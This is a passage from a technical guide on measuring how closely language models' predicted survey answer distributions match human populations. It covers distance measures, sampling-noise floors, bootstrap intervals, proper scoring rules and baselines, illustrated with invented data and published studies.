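Take an invented country that is more polarised than the running example, and three models that predict its answers:

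| Invented data | Agree strongly (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Disagree strongly (4) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Model A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Model C | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 2.2 |

C comes closest to showing the two hostile camps, while B describes a country where people are lukewarm. If we compared only means, though, A and B would score perfectly and C would score worst.

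### Four formulas

Below, p_i is the share of the population that chose option i, and q_i is the model's share. Total variation, which Meister and colleagues used, is

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population. That share is 10% for C, 30% for A and 60% for B. It ignores how far along the scale the answers would have to move.

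The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence starts at 0 and has no upper limit. With logarithms in base 2, it is 0.04 for C, 0.28 for A and 1.20 for B. It also ignores the order of the options. Swapping p and q changes the result (A's rises from 0.28 to 0.32), so a study has to state the direction. If the model gives 0% to an option that somebody chose, the divergence is infinite. *On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence* (2022) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead for this kind of reason.

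The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root:

JS distance = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

The midpoint is zero only where both shares are zero, so the result is always finite, and swapping p and q does not change it. The maximum distance is 1 with logarithms in base 2 and about 0.83 with natural logarithms, so the base matters when comparing studies. For example, A's distance is 0.27 in base 2 and 0.23 with natural logarithms, the default in the Python library SciPy.

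Papers often abbreviate both the distance and the divergence as "JSD"; *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) distinguishes them in a footnote. The divergence for A is 0.07, so a study that reported 1 minus the divergence would give A an agreement of 0.93, while one that reported 1 minus the distance would give 0.73.

The Wasserstein distance takes account of order. It uses cumulative shares: P_j is the share of the population that chose option j or any option before it, and Q_j is the same for the model. With K options one step apart, the normalised version is

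W = Σ |P_j − Q_j| / (K − 1), summed over j = 1 to K − 1

W runs from 0 to 1, and many studies report 1 − W as "alignment". The population's cumulative shares are 40, 50 and 60%, and model A's are 25, 50 and 75%. The gaps of 15, 0 and 15 points add up to 0.30, and dividing by 3 gives a W of 0.10. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as the area between the two cumulative curves.

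| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the mean (steps) | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence, population to model (base 2) | 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Wasserstein alignment | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

By total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon, C is much closer to the population than A, because C has the right share for two options and is off by ten percentage points on each of the other two. By Wasserstein distance, A and C are equally close. A would match the population if 30% of its answers moved one step outwards, and C would match if 10% of its answers moved three steps, from one end of the scale to the other. Both changes average 0.3 steps per respondent.

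The tie is reasonable, because A and C make different mistakes. A misses how strongly people feel, and C turns an even split into a 60–40 majority for agreement. Which mistake is worse depends on what the reader wants to know, and no single distance can settle that. (All four distances also tend to come out too high when samples are small, and none of them shows whether a model's answers are out of date.)

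### Ordered, unordered and hedging answers

Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". One model always predicts "a fair amount" and another always predicts "not at all". The total variation distance is 1 for both models because it ignores the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA because of cases like this. It gives the first model an alignment score of 0.67 and the second a score of 0.

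The choice of distance can change whole rankings. *On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence* notes that the normalised Wasserstein distance ranked competing systems very differently from measures that ignore order. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) objects that several other order-aware measures implicitly penalise mistakes near the ends of the scale more than mistakes in the middle.

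Wasserstein distance assumes that the steps between answers are equally wide. Going from "agree" to "disagree" may well be a bigger change than from "agree strongly" to "agree". If it counts as two steps, A's alignment rises to 0.925 while C's stays at 0.90, so they are no longer tied. The general formula in *ChronoCulture* (2026) allows for unequal steps by multiplying each cumulative gap by the width of its step and dividing by the scale's total length. Surveys rarely supply the widths, so most evaluators use equal steps. They can at least check whether a ranking stays the same when the middle step is wider.

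For unordered options, the Wasserstein distance depends on the order in which they are listed. Suppose a question about the country's biggest problem had four options, crime, jobs, health and climate. Model C would have ten percentage points too many on crime and ten too few on climate. Its alignment would be 0.90 if crime were listed first and climate last, but 0.97 if they were adjacent. The total variation distance would be 0.10 in both cases.

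*Reward Model Perspectives* and *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) therefore use the Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered answers and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. Deciding which answers are ordered takes some judgement. *Reading Between the Tokens* treats education as unordered, although its levels run from low to high. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses total variation for unordered questions. Total variation equals the Wasserstein distance when every option is one step from every other, so averaging these two across a mixed questionnaire makes more sense than averaging Wasserstein with Jensen-Shannon. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance for every question in GlobalOpinionQA, including those with agreement scales, though they say their method would work with other measures.

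Some studies combine measures. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon separately and also averages them with equal weights. That average would be 0.10 for C, 0.19 for A and 0.36 for B. It breaks the tie in favour of C only because Jensen-Shannon, which makes up half of the score, ignores the order of the response categories, so the separate figures are more useful.

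Hedging options such as "neither good nor bad" need a position on the scale. Pew sometimes lists them last, after "very good" and "very bad". If an evaluator numbered the options 1, 2 and 3 in that order, "neither" would be further from "very good" than "very bad" is. Santurkar and colleagues put it at 1.5, the mean of the other two.

This creates a small problem with their formula, which divides the distance by the number of options minus one. For this question the divisor is 2, but the two furthest answers are only 1 apart, so no model could score below 0.5. *ChronoCulture* avoids this by dividing by the length of the scale.

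Placing "neither" at the midpoint of the scale also penalizes evasive models too little. In a country split evenly between "very good" and "very bad", a model that always answers "neither" gets the same Wasserstein score as one that always answers "very good", though nobody in the country chose "neither". An evaluator should therefore report the share of hedged answers separately. "Don't know" and refusals have no sensible position on the scale, so the distance should exclude them. "Depends on the situation" may not have one either. It appears next to "not a moral issue" in the GlobalOpinionQA question about unmarried sex, where it's safer to treat all four options as unordered.

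### When a model matches a group because its answers are evenly spread

A model can score well on these measures even if its answers use no information about the population. A model that gives 25% to every option of every question would have a Wasserstein alignment of 0.97 with the running example's 2018 shares and, as model A shows, 0.90 with the polarised country. The difference comes entirely from how evenly each country's answers are spread, so it doesn't show that the model represents the first country better.

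Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that this explains much of the early evidence about whose opinions models reflect. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The survey covers subjects such as sex, health insurance and income. They measured the probability that models gave to each answer letter, and found that models favoured whichever option was labelled A. To cancel out this bias, they repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

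After this correction, untuned models gave nearly equal shares to every option, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more, but their answers were still spread more evenly than people's. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but its answers were closer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

When the researchers compared the models with each of the 50 states, every model seemed to agree most with the states whose answers were most evenly spread. They found the same pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that untuned models were closest to Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and that models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. In those polls, the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories, while people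 over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers within theirs.

Census questions are hard to apply to a model, because it has no sex or health insurance. The opinion polls don't have this problem. But the main prompts didn't ask the models to predict a particular population's answers, so the critique applies more to a model's default answers than to its forecasts.

An evaluator can control for the problem by varying the order of the options and averaging, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Another way is to compare the model's predictions for different populations with the answers of just one. If a model has learned something about Jordan, its forecast for Jordan should be closer to Jordanian answers than its forecast for Sweden is, and the evenness of Jordanian opinion can't explain that difference.

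The third control is to score the model against equal shares. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use

S = 100 × (1 − TV(p, q) / TV(p, u))

where u gives every option the same share. A perfect model scores 100 and model A scores 0. C scores 67 and B scores −100. (With Wasserstein in place of total variation, C would also score 0, because it ties with A.)

The score becomes unstable when a population's responses are close to an even split. The earlier verbalised answer to the running example was within five points of the survey on every option, but it would score −40. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average TV(p, u) over a whole dataset.

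Of 45 models tested on 20 datasets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Instruction tuning improved predictions where people largely agreed and made them worse where people were divided.

So the better models of 2025 already captured more than an equal split across answers would suggest, and the original diagnosis also doesn't fit newer tuned models that keep giving a single answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) repeated OpinionQA questions 50 times for each of 100 combinations of question and persona. In 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time. A model like that has the most trouble with divided groups. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to match more social groups on questions where people's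 answers varied more.

Verbalised distributions, by contrast, tend to be too even, which can still favour evenly divided populations. The direction of the bias depends on how the evaluator gets the distribution, so the controls are still necessary.

### When another measure gave another verdict

Security researchers often struggle to recruit experts for surveys. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested whether six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, could reproduce the published answers of 20 people who handle security alarms. Scored by 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the models looked close to the experts. The researchers also computed the chi-square divergence,

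χ² = Σ (q_i − p_i)² / p_i

and this ranked the models very differently and showed large mismatches for most of them. Dividing by p_i makes errors on rare answers expensive. If 1% of people choose an option and the model predicts 10%, that adds 0.81 to the total, while the same nine-point error on an option chosen by 50% adds only 0.016. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models got the general shape right but gave too much weight to rare options.

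Neither conclusion is very secure. Subtracting the divergence instead of the distance raises every model's score, and even model B would get 0.72. With 20 respondents, a "rare option" may be one person's answer, and χ² is infinite if the model predicts an answer that nobody gave. The χ² distance is more useful when the sample is large and a small minority's view matters.

Measuring errors in the mean and the spread separately can show why a score is bad. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used 84 political questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into twenty groups by race, gender and ideology. They compared asking GPT-4o-mini for the percentages with having it simulate twenty individuals.

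The stated percentages had a lower Wasserstein distance than the simulated individuals in 77% of the 1,680 cases, mainly because the simulated individuals varied too little. Their standard deviation was on average 0.423 lower than that of real people, often because all twenty gave the same answer. The stated percentages were slightly too spread out, by 0.042. When a group really was almost unanimous, simulating individuals sometimes worked better.

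The two errors also differed between groups. Compared with predictions for moderates, those for very conservative groups had a larger error in the mean (by 0.065) and slightly less excess spread. Predictions for liberals had a barely larger error in the mean but 0.032 more excess spread. A developer would need to correct the predicted mean for very conservative groups and the predicted spread for liberals.

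The figures in the study by Gong and colleagues can't all be on the same scale. On a common scale, the difference between two means can never exceed the Wasserstein distance, but the average error in the mean is 0.147 and the average Wasserstein distance is only 0.090. Comparisons within one measure are still valid. Evaluators can check their own code by testing whether any difference in means exceeds the Wasserstein distance.

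Some scores favor a model whose answers vary less than the population's. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries and compared each simulated person's answer with a real person's. For an ordered question with K options, their "soft accuracy" is 1 − d/(K − 1), where d is the number of steps between the two answers. Fine-tuning raised soft accuracy for all six models, by up to 11.9 points out of 100.

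In the polarised country, soft accuracy can give a higher score to a model that matches the population less well. A model that has no information about the individuals and answers "agree" every time has an average soft accuracy of 0.57. A model that draws its answers from the population's exact shares scores only 0.51, because it often pairs an answer from one camp with a person from the other. Wasserstein alignment, which compares the two whole distributions, is 0.57 for the first model and 1 for the second.

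Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured diversity, the average dissimilarity between a model's answers for people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. On one question, 53.8% of people said that they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. That answer is one step from "somewhat" on a four-point scale, so it still gets two-thirds of the credit for each person who chose "somewhat". The target for diversity is the human figure rather than a maximum, because random answers would also score highly.

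A model can match the population's answer shares on every question and still combine the answers wrongly. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. For each pair of questions, he calculated how strongly the answers correlated across people and across runs of a model. His "self-correlation distance" measures the overall gap between these two sets of correlations.

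With sampled answers and step-by-step reasoning, Mistral came closest to the United States population on single questions. The mean squared difference between its average answers and Americans' was 0.022, similar to the gaps between Western countries, and its KL divergence was 0.26. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while human populations differed from each other by only 0.64 to 0.95. Llama 3 did worse on single questions, with a mean squared difference of 0.059 and a KL divergence of 1.47, but better on self-correlation distance, at 1.29. Each run was one long conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, which may have made its answers more consistent than people's.

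Williams and colleagues found a similar reversal on 193 questions. A model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups matched those groups' answers to single questions better than a model prompted with personas did. The prompted model was slightly better at matching the correlations between answers to different questions, though neither model came close to those in people's answers. The researchers calculated each correlation across the averages of ten groups, so the correlations are weak evidence of which views individuals hold together.

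### Which measures to report

| Kind of question | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Difference in percentage points | Nothing more: total variation and Wasserstein both equal this |
| Ordered scale | Normalised Wasserstein | Signed errors in the mean and standard deviation |
| Ordered scale with "neither" | Wasserstein, with "neither" at the midpoint | Difference in the "neither" share |
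| Unordered options | Total variation | Error for each option |
| "Choose all that apply" | Average error across options, each treated as yes or no | Error for each option |
| "Don't know" and refusals | Difference in percentage points | Scores for the other options, rescaled to 100% |
| Several linked questions | The measures above for each question | Difference between the correlations of people's and the model's answers |

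The Jensen-Shannon distance is worth adding for comparison with GlobalOpinionQA results, provided that the evaluator states the logarithm base. KL divergence is a poor main measure for survey data because empty options are common.

Every score also needs a baseline. A distribution that gives every answer an equal share sets a lower standard, and differences between people set a more demanding one. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the labels that a group of models gave to texts had a total variation of 0.49 from human labels. People differed from each other by 0.45, and a randomised model differed from them by 0.75, so the models' score was close to the level of human disagreement. For national opinion, the distance between two neighbouring countries is a useful baseline.

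For the polarised country, an evaluator who followed the table would report that A and C both have an alignment of 0.90, no better than equal shares. A has the right mean, but its standard deviation is 0.24 steps too small. C has almost the right standard deviation, but its mean is 0.30 steps too far towards agreement.

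## Allowing for survey error when scoring a model

A model that predicted the running example's population perfectly would still not match the survey, because 20, 26, 29 and 25% are the shares in a sample, and the true shares probably differ a little. The distance between a model and a survey therefore includes sampling error. The average distance for a perfect model is called the noise floor.

### Deriving the floor

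When two distributions are close, the Jensen-Shannon divergence in natural units is approximately

JSD ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂_i − p_i)² / p_i

Here p_i is the true share, which a perfect model gives, and p̂_i is the survey's share. With an effective sample size of n, the squared difference averages p_i(1 − p_i)/n. Dividing by p_i leaves (1 − p_i)/n, and adding this up over K options gives (K − 1)/n, because the shares sum to 1. So the expected divergence is

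E[JSD] ≈ (K − 1) / (8n)

For four options and an effective sample of 800, this is 0.00047. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to 0.00068 in base 2, and taking the square root gives a distance of about 0.026. A perfect model would score above 0.042 in about one in twenty surveys. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) uses a similar expansion to show that the divergence between two texts' word frequencies is also biased in finite samples.

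The floor for total variation depends on the shares themselves. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, use

E[TV] ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) Σ √(p_i(1 − p_i))

and the same reasoning works for the Wasserstein distance with cumulative shares. These are the floors for the 2018 shares:

| Effective sample size | Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | Total variation | Wasserstein |
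|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 800 (the country) | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.025 |
| 53 (the minority of 80 people) | 0.101 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

If the model's distribution comes from k independently sampled answers, its sampling error also raises the floor, so 1/n becomes 1/n + 1/k. With 30 sampled answers, the Jensen-Shannon floor for the country is 0.137, nearly all of it from the model's sampling error.

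### How the floor creates false rankings

The floor is higher where the sample is smaller, so a model can seem to do worst on the countries with the smallest samples. Suppose a model's true Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.040 from country A and 0.030 from country B, and the effective sample sizes are 2,500 and 400. The measured distances will typically be about 0.043 and 0.047, which puts the countries in the wrong order. Subtracting each country's floor corrects this on average. The evaluator has to subtract divergences and then take the square root, because distances aren't additive.

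Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared eight models with groups of Americans defined by up to three traits, using 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. Rare combinations of traits initially seemed hardest to simulate, partly because of sampling noise. The total variation for Republican atheists, for example, was 0.277, but expected sampling noise accounted for 0.099 of this, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups. When they kept only groups with at least 100 respondents, rarity had no clear relationship with error.

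Their subtraction of the noise floor is approximate. When a model's real error is much larger than the noise, the noise adds little to the total variation, so subtracting the whole floor makes the model look too good.

Evaluators who have the respondent file can also measure the noise directly, by splitting the respondents into two random halves and calculating the distance between the halves' response distributions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos got 0.079 for groups defined by one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's errors for these groups were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269. Much of the apparent increase in error with each added trait could therefore be noise.

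The distance between halves is about twice the floor for a perfect model. Each half has half the respondents, which multiplies the error by √2, and comparing two noisy samples multiplies it by √2 again. These figures therefore understate how far GPT-4o-mini was above its floor. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) instead used 1,000 pairs of resamples from the European Social Survey, and reported how far each method's error exceeded the typical difference within a pair. If each resample is as large as the original survey, the typical difference is higher than the floor by a factor of only √2.

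### Putting an interval on the score

A corrected score is still an estimate. To attach an interval to it:

1. Compute the floor for each question and population from the number of options and the effective sample size.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of respondents and another of the model's runs. Recalculate both distributions and the divergence between them.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and subtract twice the floor from every result. The original survey already contains sampling error once, and resampling adds it again.
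4. Take the middle 95% of the results, set any negative limit to zero, and convert the limits to distances.
5. To compare two models, score both on the same resamples and take the difference each time.

The verbalised answer to the running example (18, 30, 32 and 20%) has a measured Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.063, or 0.057 after correction. The 95% interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.09, but would be about 0.04 to 0.10 without the subtraction in step 3.

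The bootstrap should include the model's runs because they can vary as much as the survey. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated one wave four times with GPT-4o-mini, the model's response distributions for the same group and question differed between runs by a total variation distance of about 0.119.

Using the same resamples for two models matters because the same survey error affects both scores. Suppose one model's estimate of total agreement in the running example is 50% and another's is 52%. The survey estimate is 46%, with a margin of 3.5 points, so the intervals for the two errors are 0.5–7.5 and 2.5–9.5 points. These intervals overlap heavily, but the first model is closer in more than 99% of resamples, because it is closer whenever the resampled share is below 51%. The floor also cancels when the evaluator compares two models' divergences on one survey, so it mostly affects comparisons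 between countries or groups.

### Scoring individual answers

Another way to deal with the floor is to score the model's distribution against each respondent's answer and average the scores. This works if the score is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The "soft accuracy" that Zhang and colleagues used is not proper, so it can favour a model that always answers "agree".

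The log score is a proper scoring rule. It equals −log q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose, and lower is better. On the 2018 answers, the model's verbalised distribution averages 2.004 bits, which is slightly worse than the 2.000 bits from using no information and giving every answer equal probability.

For ordered scales, the ranked probability score also takes account of how far away the answer was:

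RPS = Σ (Q_j − O_j)² / (K − 1), summed over j = 1 to K − 1

Q_j is the model's cumulative share, and O_j is 1 if the person chose option j or an earlier one, and 0 otherwise. The verbalised distribution scores 0.10 for a person who answered "disagree" and 0.33 for one who answered "agree strongly".

A small sample makes these averages less precise but does not bias them upwards, as long as the model wasn't fitted to the respondents it is scored on. This means there is no floor to subtract. However, even a perfect model doesn't score zero, because people in the same population give different answers. The best possible score is unknown, so the score is mainly useful for comparing one forecast with another.

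That other forecast must not come from the same respondents either. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scored models' forecasts for 100 people against a baseline forecast, the answer frequencies of 163 others. It reported each model's percentage improvement over that baseline, with an interval computed by resampling respondents. It also mixed a uniform distribution into every forecast at 1% weight to keep the log score finite.

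*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) sampled about 100 respondents per question from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, but estimated the human distributions from the full datasets, which keeps those estimates stable. If the full datasets include the sampled respondents, the human baseline has a slight advantage, but this hardly matters in a large survey.

People's inconsistency also limits how well anyone can predict individual answers. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), people who answered 68 questions twice gave the same answer 82% of the time on average, and a language model predicted their answers with 76% accuracy. A model could score somewhat above 82%. If everyone gave their usual answer to a two-option question 90% of the time, their two answers would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that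 always predicted each person's usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

### Norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested whether survey error could explain models' poor results on cultural differences. The benchmark was a 2023–2024 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5, each pairing one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. The researchers asked four models five times to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario.

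They measured two kinds of error. To see whether the models exaggerated or understated differences between societies, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. To see whether the models correctly identified which societies were more permissive, they correlated the two sets of figures across societies.

Half of the societies' averages came from 54 ratings or fewer, so noise could have affected both measures. Noise makes societies look more different than they are, which would make a model's estimates seem too similar. It also weakens correlations. To correct for this, Eriksson and colleagues split each society's respondents in half and calculated each half's average for every scenario.

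If r is the correlation between the halves across societies, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the full sample:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation with the survey that a perfect model could be expected to reach. It averaged 0.90 over the 150 scenarios, so about a fifth of the variance between societies was noise. To estimate the spread, the researchers used the covariance between the halves, which keeps only the differences that appear in both.

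| Model | Spread, % of survey's | Corrected for noise | Correlation | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 54% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 47% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 52% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 51% | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The corrections improved every model's score slightly, but the models still reproduced only about half of the real differences between societies and were poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. Sampling noise therefore does not explain their errors.

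The corrected correlations favor the models because the correction also removes the noise in the models' own answers. GPT-5.4 gained the most because its estimates were the least repeatable, but someone who asks it once still gets a noisy answer. The corrected spreads exclude only the survey's noise, and removing the models' noise as well would lower them further.

Resampling scenarios gave an interval of 42–57% for GPT-5's 49%, while resampling whole behaviours gave 38–62%. The wider interval is safer because ten scenarios about kissing are not ten independent tests. GPT-5's correlation varied widely by behaviour, averaging 0.62 for kissing and only 0.07 for talking.

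Eriksson and colleagues also checked whether ranking societies by model error could be misleading. All four models had smaller errors in more developed societies, with correlations between error and development of −0.52 to −0.77. Allowing for each society's sampling noise barely changed the correlations (−0.49 to −0.76). But in more developed societies, norms also tended to be more typical and ratings tended to vary more between scenarios. Accounting for these two traits removed most or all of the relationship.

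Splitting a sample can't reveal a bias that both halves share. On average, 70% of each society's participants were students, and none of the samples were nationally representative. The high share of students probably did not cause the main result. In the 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages were almost identical to the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The study compared only averages, so it doesn't show whether the models could predict how divided each society was.

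### A model's worth in respondents

A distance of 0.057 means little to most readers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, by Huang, Wu and Wang, instead expresses a model's accuracy as a number of people. It treats the model as if each answer came from one person in a hidden pool of real people, and estimates the size of that pool.

The method relies on the fact that extra simulated answers don't correct a model's bias. If 40% of people agree but the model says "agree" 60% of the time, more answers only narrow the interval around 60%, until it no longer includes 40%. The better the model, the more answers an evaluator can use before this happens. For a 95% interval, the steps are:

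1. Collect questions that people have already answered and that resemble the ones the model will face. Simulate many answers to each.
2. For a given number k, calculate a confidence interval for each question from its first k simulated answers, using double the usual variance.
3. Count the questions whose interval misses the human average.
4. Find the largest k at which no more than 2.5% of the intervals miss, provided that this also holds for every smaller k.
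5. Divide k by 2 to undo the doubling. The result is the estimated size of the pool.

The limit in step 4 is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human survey average has its own sampling error. When an interval misses the true figure, the survey average falls outside the interval on the same side at least about half the time, so the count includes at least about half of the misses.

Huang, Wu and Wang tested eight models. On OpinionQA, GPT-4o ranked first, equivalent to a pool of about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When predicting how often pupils would answer each of 412 school mathematics questions correctly, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. Over 100 random splits of the questions, intervals based on the chosen k missed about as often as intended, or less often.

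The figure of 58 is more useful for ranking models than as a literal substitute for 58 interviews. The experiments used a very cautious type of interval. At GPT-4o's k of about 116, it extends at least 0.36 either side of the estimate on OpinionQA's scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary interval from 58 real people would extend only about 0.15, assuming a standard deviation of 0.6. A stricter formula would have given GPT-4o a smaller pool.

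### Which baselines a score needs

The noise floor shows how well a perfect model would do. An evaluator should also compare the model with a baseline forecast. One baseline is the pooled human distribution, which combines all the groups or conditions in a study and predicts the same shares for each. It is much harder to beat than a forecast that gives every response an equal share. If a model does no better than the pool, its score is not evidence that it captures anything specific to a particular group or condition.

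In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such baselines with an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 people said whether they would buy instant noodles, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would buy, under 12 promotions. Ten models answered in the role of those people.

| Forecast of packs bought | Wasserstein distance, in packs |
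|---|---|
| Pooled human distribution | 0.641 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 1.467 |
| Everyone buys the average number for that promotion | 2.665 |
| Every quantity equally likely | 4.623 |

No model beat the pooled distribution on quantity, even though the models were given the promotion each person had seen and the pool did not include it. Moon and colleagues conclude that judging models by averages alone can be misleading. But the pool also had a smaller error in the average number of packs (0.582) than any model, so comparing the models' averages with the pool's would also have shown the problem here.

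The pool had two advantages. The promotions had only modest effects, so ignoring them added little error, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. The pool also came from the same 52 people whose answers it was predicting, so it shared their sampling error. If purchases were roughly normally distributed, even a perfect model of Korean shoppers would be about 0.6 packs away from a sample this small, and might not beat the pool either. The best model tested was more than twice as far away, so sampling error doesn't fully explain its result.

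On brand choice, five of the ten models beat the pool. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pool, so it had learned something about how promotions affect which brand people buy.

For a country's response distribution, the equivalent baseline is the average distribution of the other countries in the survey. Leaving out the country being tested keeps its sampling error out of the baseline.

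## Testing whether a model tracks change

A good alignment score for 2018 is weak evidence that a model's answers reflect any change since 2012. In the running example, a model that repeats the 2012 survey result for 2018 answers 15, 25, 35 and 25%. Its cumulative shares are off by 5, 6 and 0 points, which gives a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.11/3 and an alignment of 0.963. The verbalised answer of 18, 30, 32 and 20% scores 0.970, and so does giving every option 25%.

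Most opinion changes slowly, so a model can often score well by repeating an old survey. The benchmark *ChronoCulture* contains 10,360 pairs of survey results, each comparing answers to the same question in the same country in an older and a newer year. In 8,142 pairs (79%), the distribution moved by less than 0.10, so a model that repeated the older result would score above 0.90. Some of the remaining pairs show large shifts. For example, the share of Bangladeshis who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, and a model that repeated the 1996 answers would score 0.75 against the 2018 survey.

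*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, by Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, distinguishes *snapshot alignment* from *change alignment*. Snapshot alignment is how close a model places a population to its most recent surveyed position. Change alignment is how well the model reproduces the direction, rate, timing and reversals of the population's movement.

### Which wave a model resembles

An evaluator can compare a model's answers with several past waves of a survey and see which they match best. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* did this with 75 questions shared by waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey. The models gave percentages for each question, and the study scored these by Wasserstein alignment. Agreement was highest with wave 7, the latest.

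For each model, the comparison covered only countries that the model already matched as well as the worldwide average of human answers did, to within 0.02. Three models matched too few countries to be included, and the rest had between five and eight each. For GPT-5, they were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay.

The researchers also used wave 7 to choose the countries. Any good match is partly luck, and luck in wave 7 doesn't carry over to waves 5 and 6, so the chosen countries would tend to fit wave 7 best even if the model had no bias towards the present.

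The basic prompt asked how "humans may respond", without naming a country or a year. A single fixed answer can match 2018 responses better than 2006 responses, so a better match to 2018 doesn't show whether the model would answer differently if asked about 2006. GPT-5's average alignment across all 66 countries in wave 7 was 0.862, well below what an outdated survey would usually score, though the survey scores are for other questions and assume the country is known.

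### Forty countries and three prompts

Daryani and colleagues asked about particular years. They included every country surveyed in wave 7 of the World Values Survey and in at least two of waves 4 to 6. This gave 40 countries and 134 country-wave combinations, with fieldwork from about 1999 to 2023. Fourteen countries had four waves and 26 had three.

The researchers asked four models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map: Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The first prompt described only "a population of adults", the second named a country, and the third named a country and a survey year. They averaged ten answers to each question before placing a model on the map.

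To decide what each country had really done, they joined its surveyed positions into a path and calculated

straightness = distance from first to last position / total length of the path

A country that never turns has a straightness of 1, while one that moves 0.20 units in one direction and then 0.15 straight back has a straightness of 0.05/0.35, or 0.14. The researchers resampled the respondents 2,000 times to get an interval for each country's straightness, and sorted the paths as follows.

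| Class | Rule | Countries |
|---|---|---|
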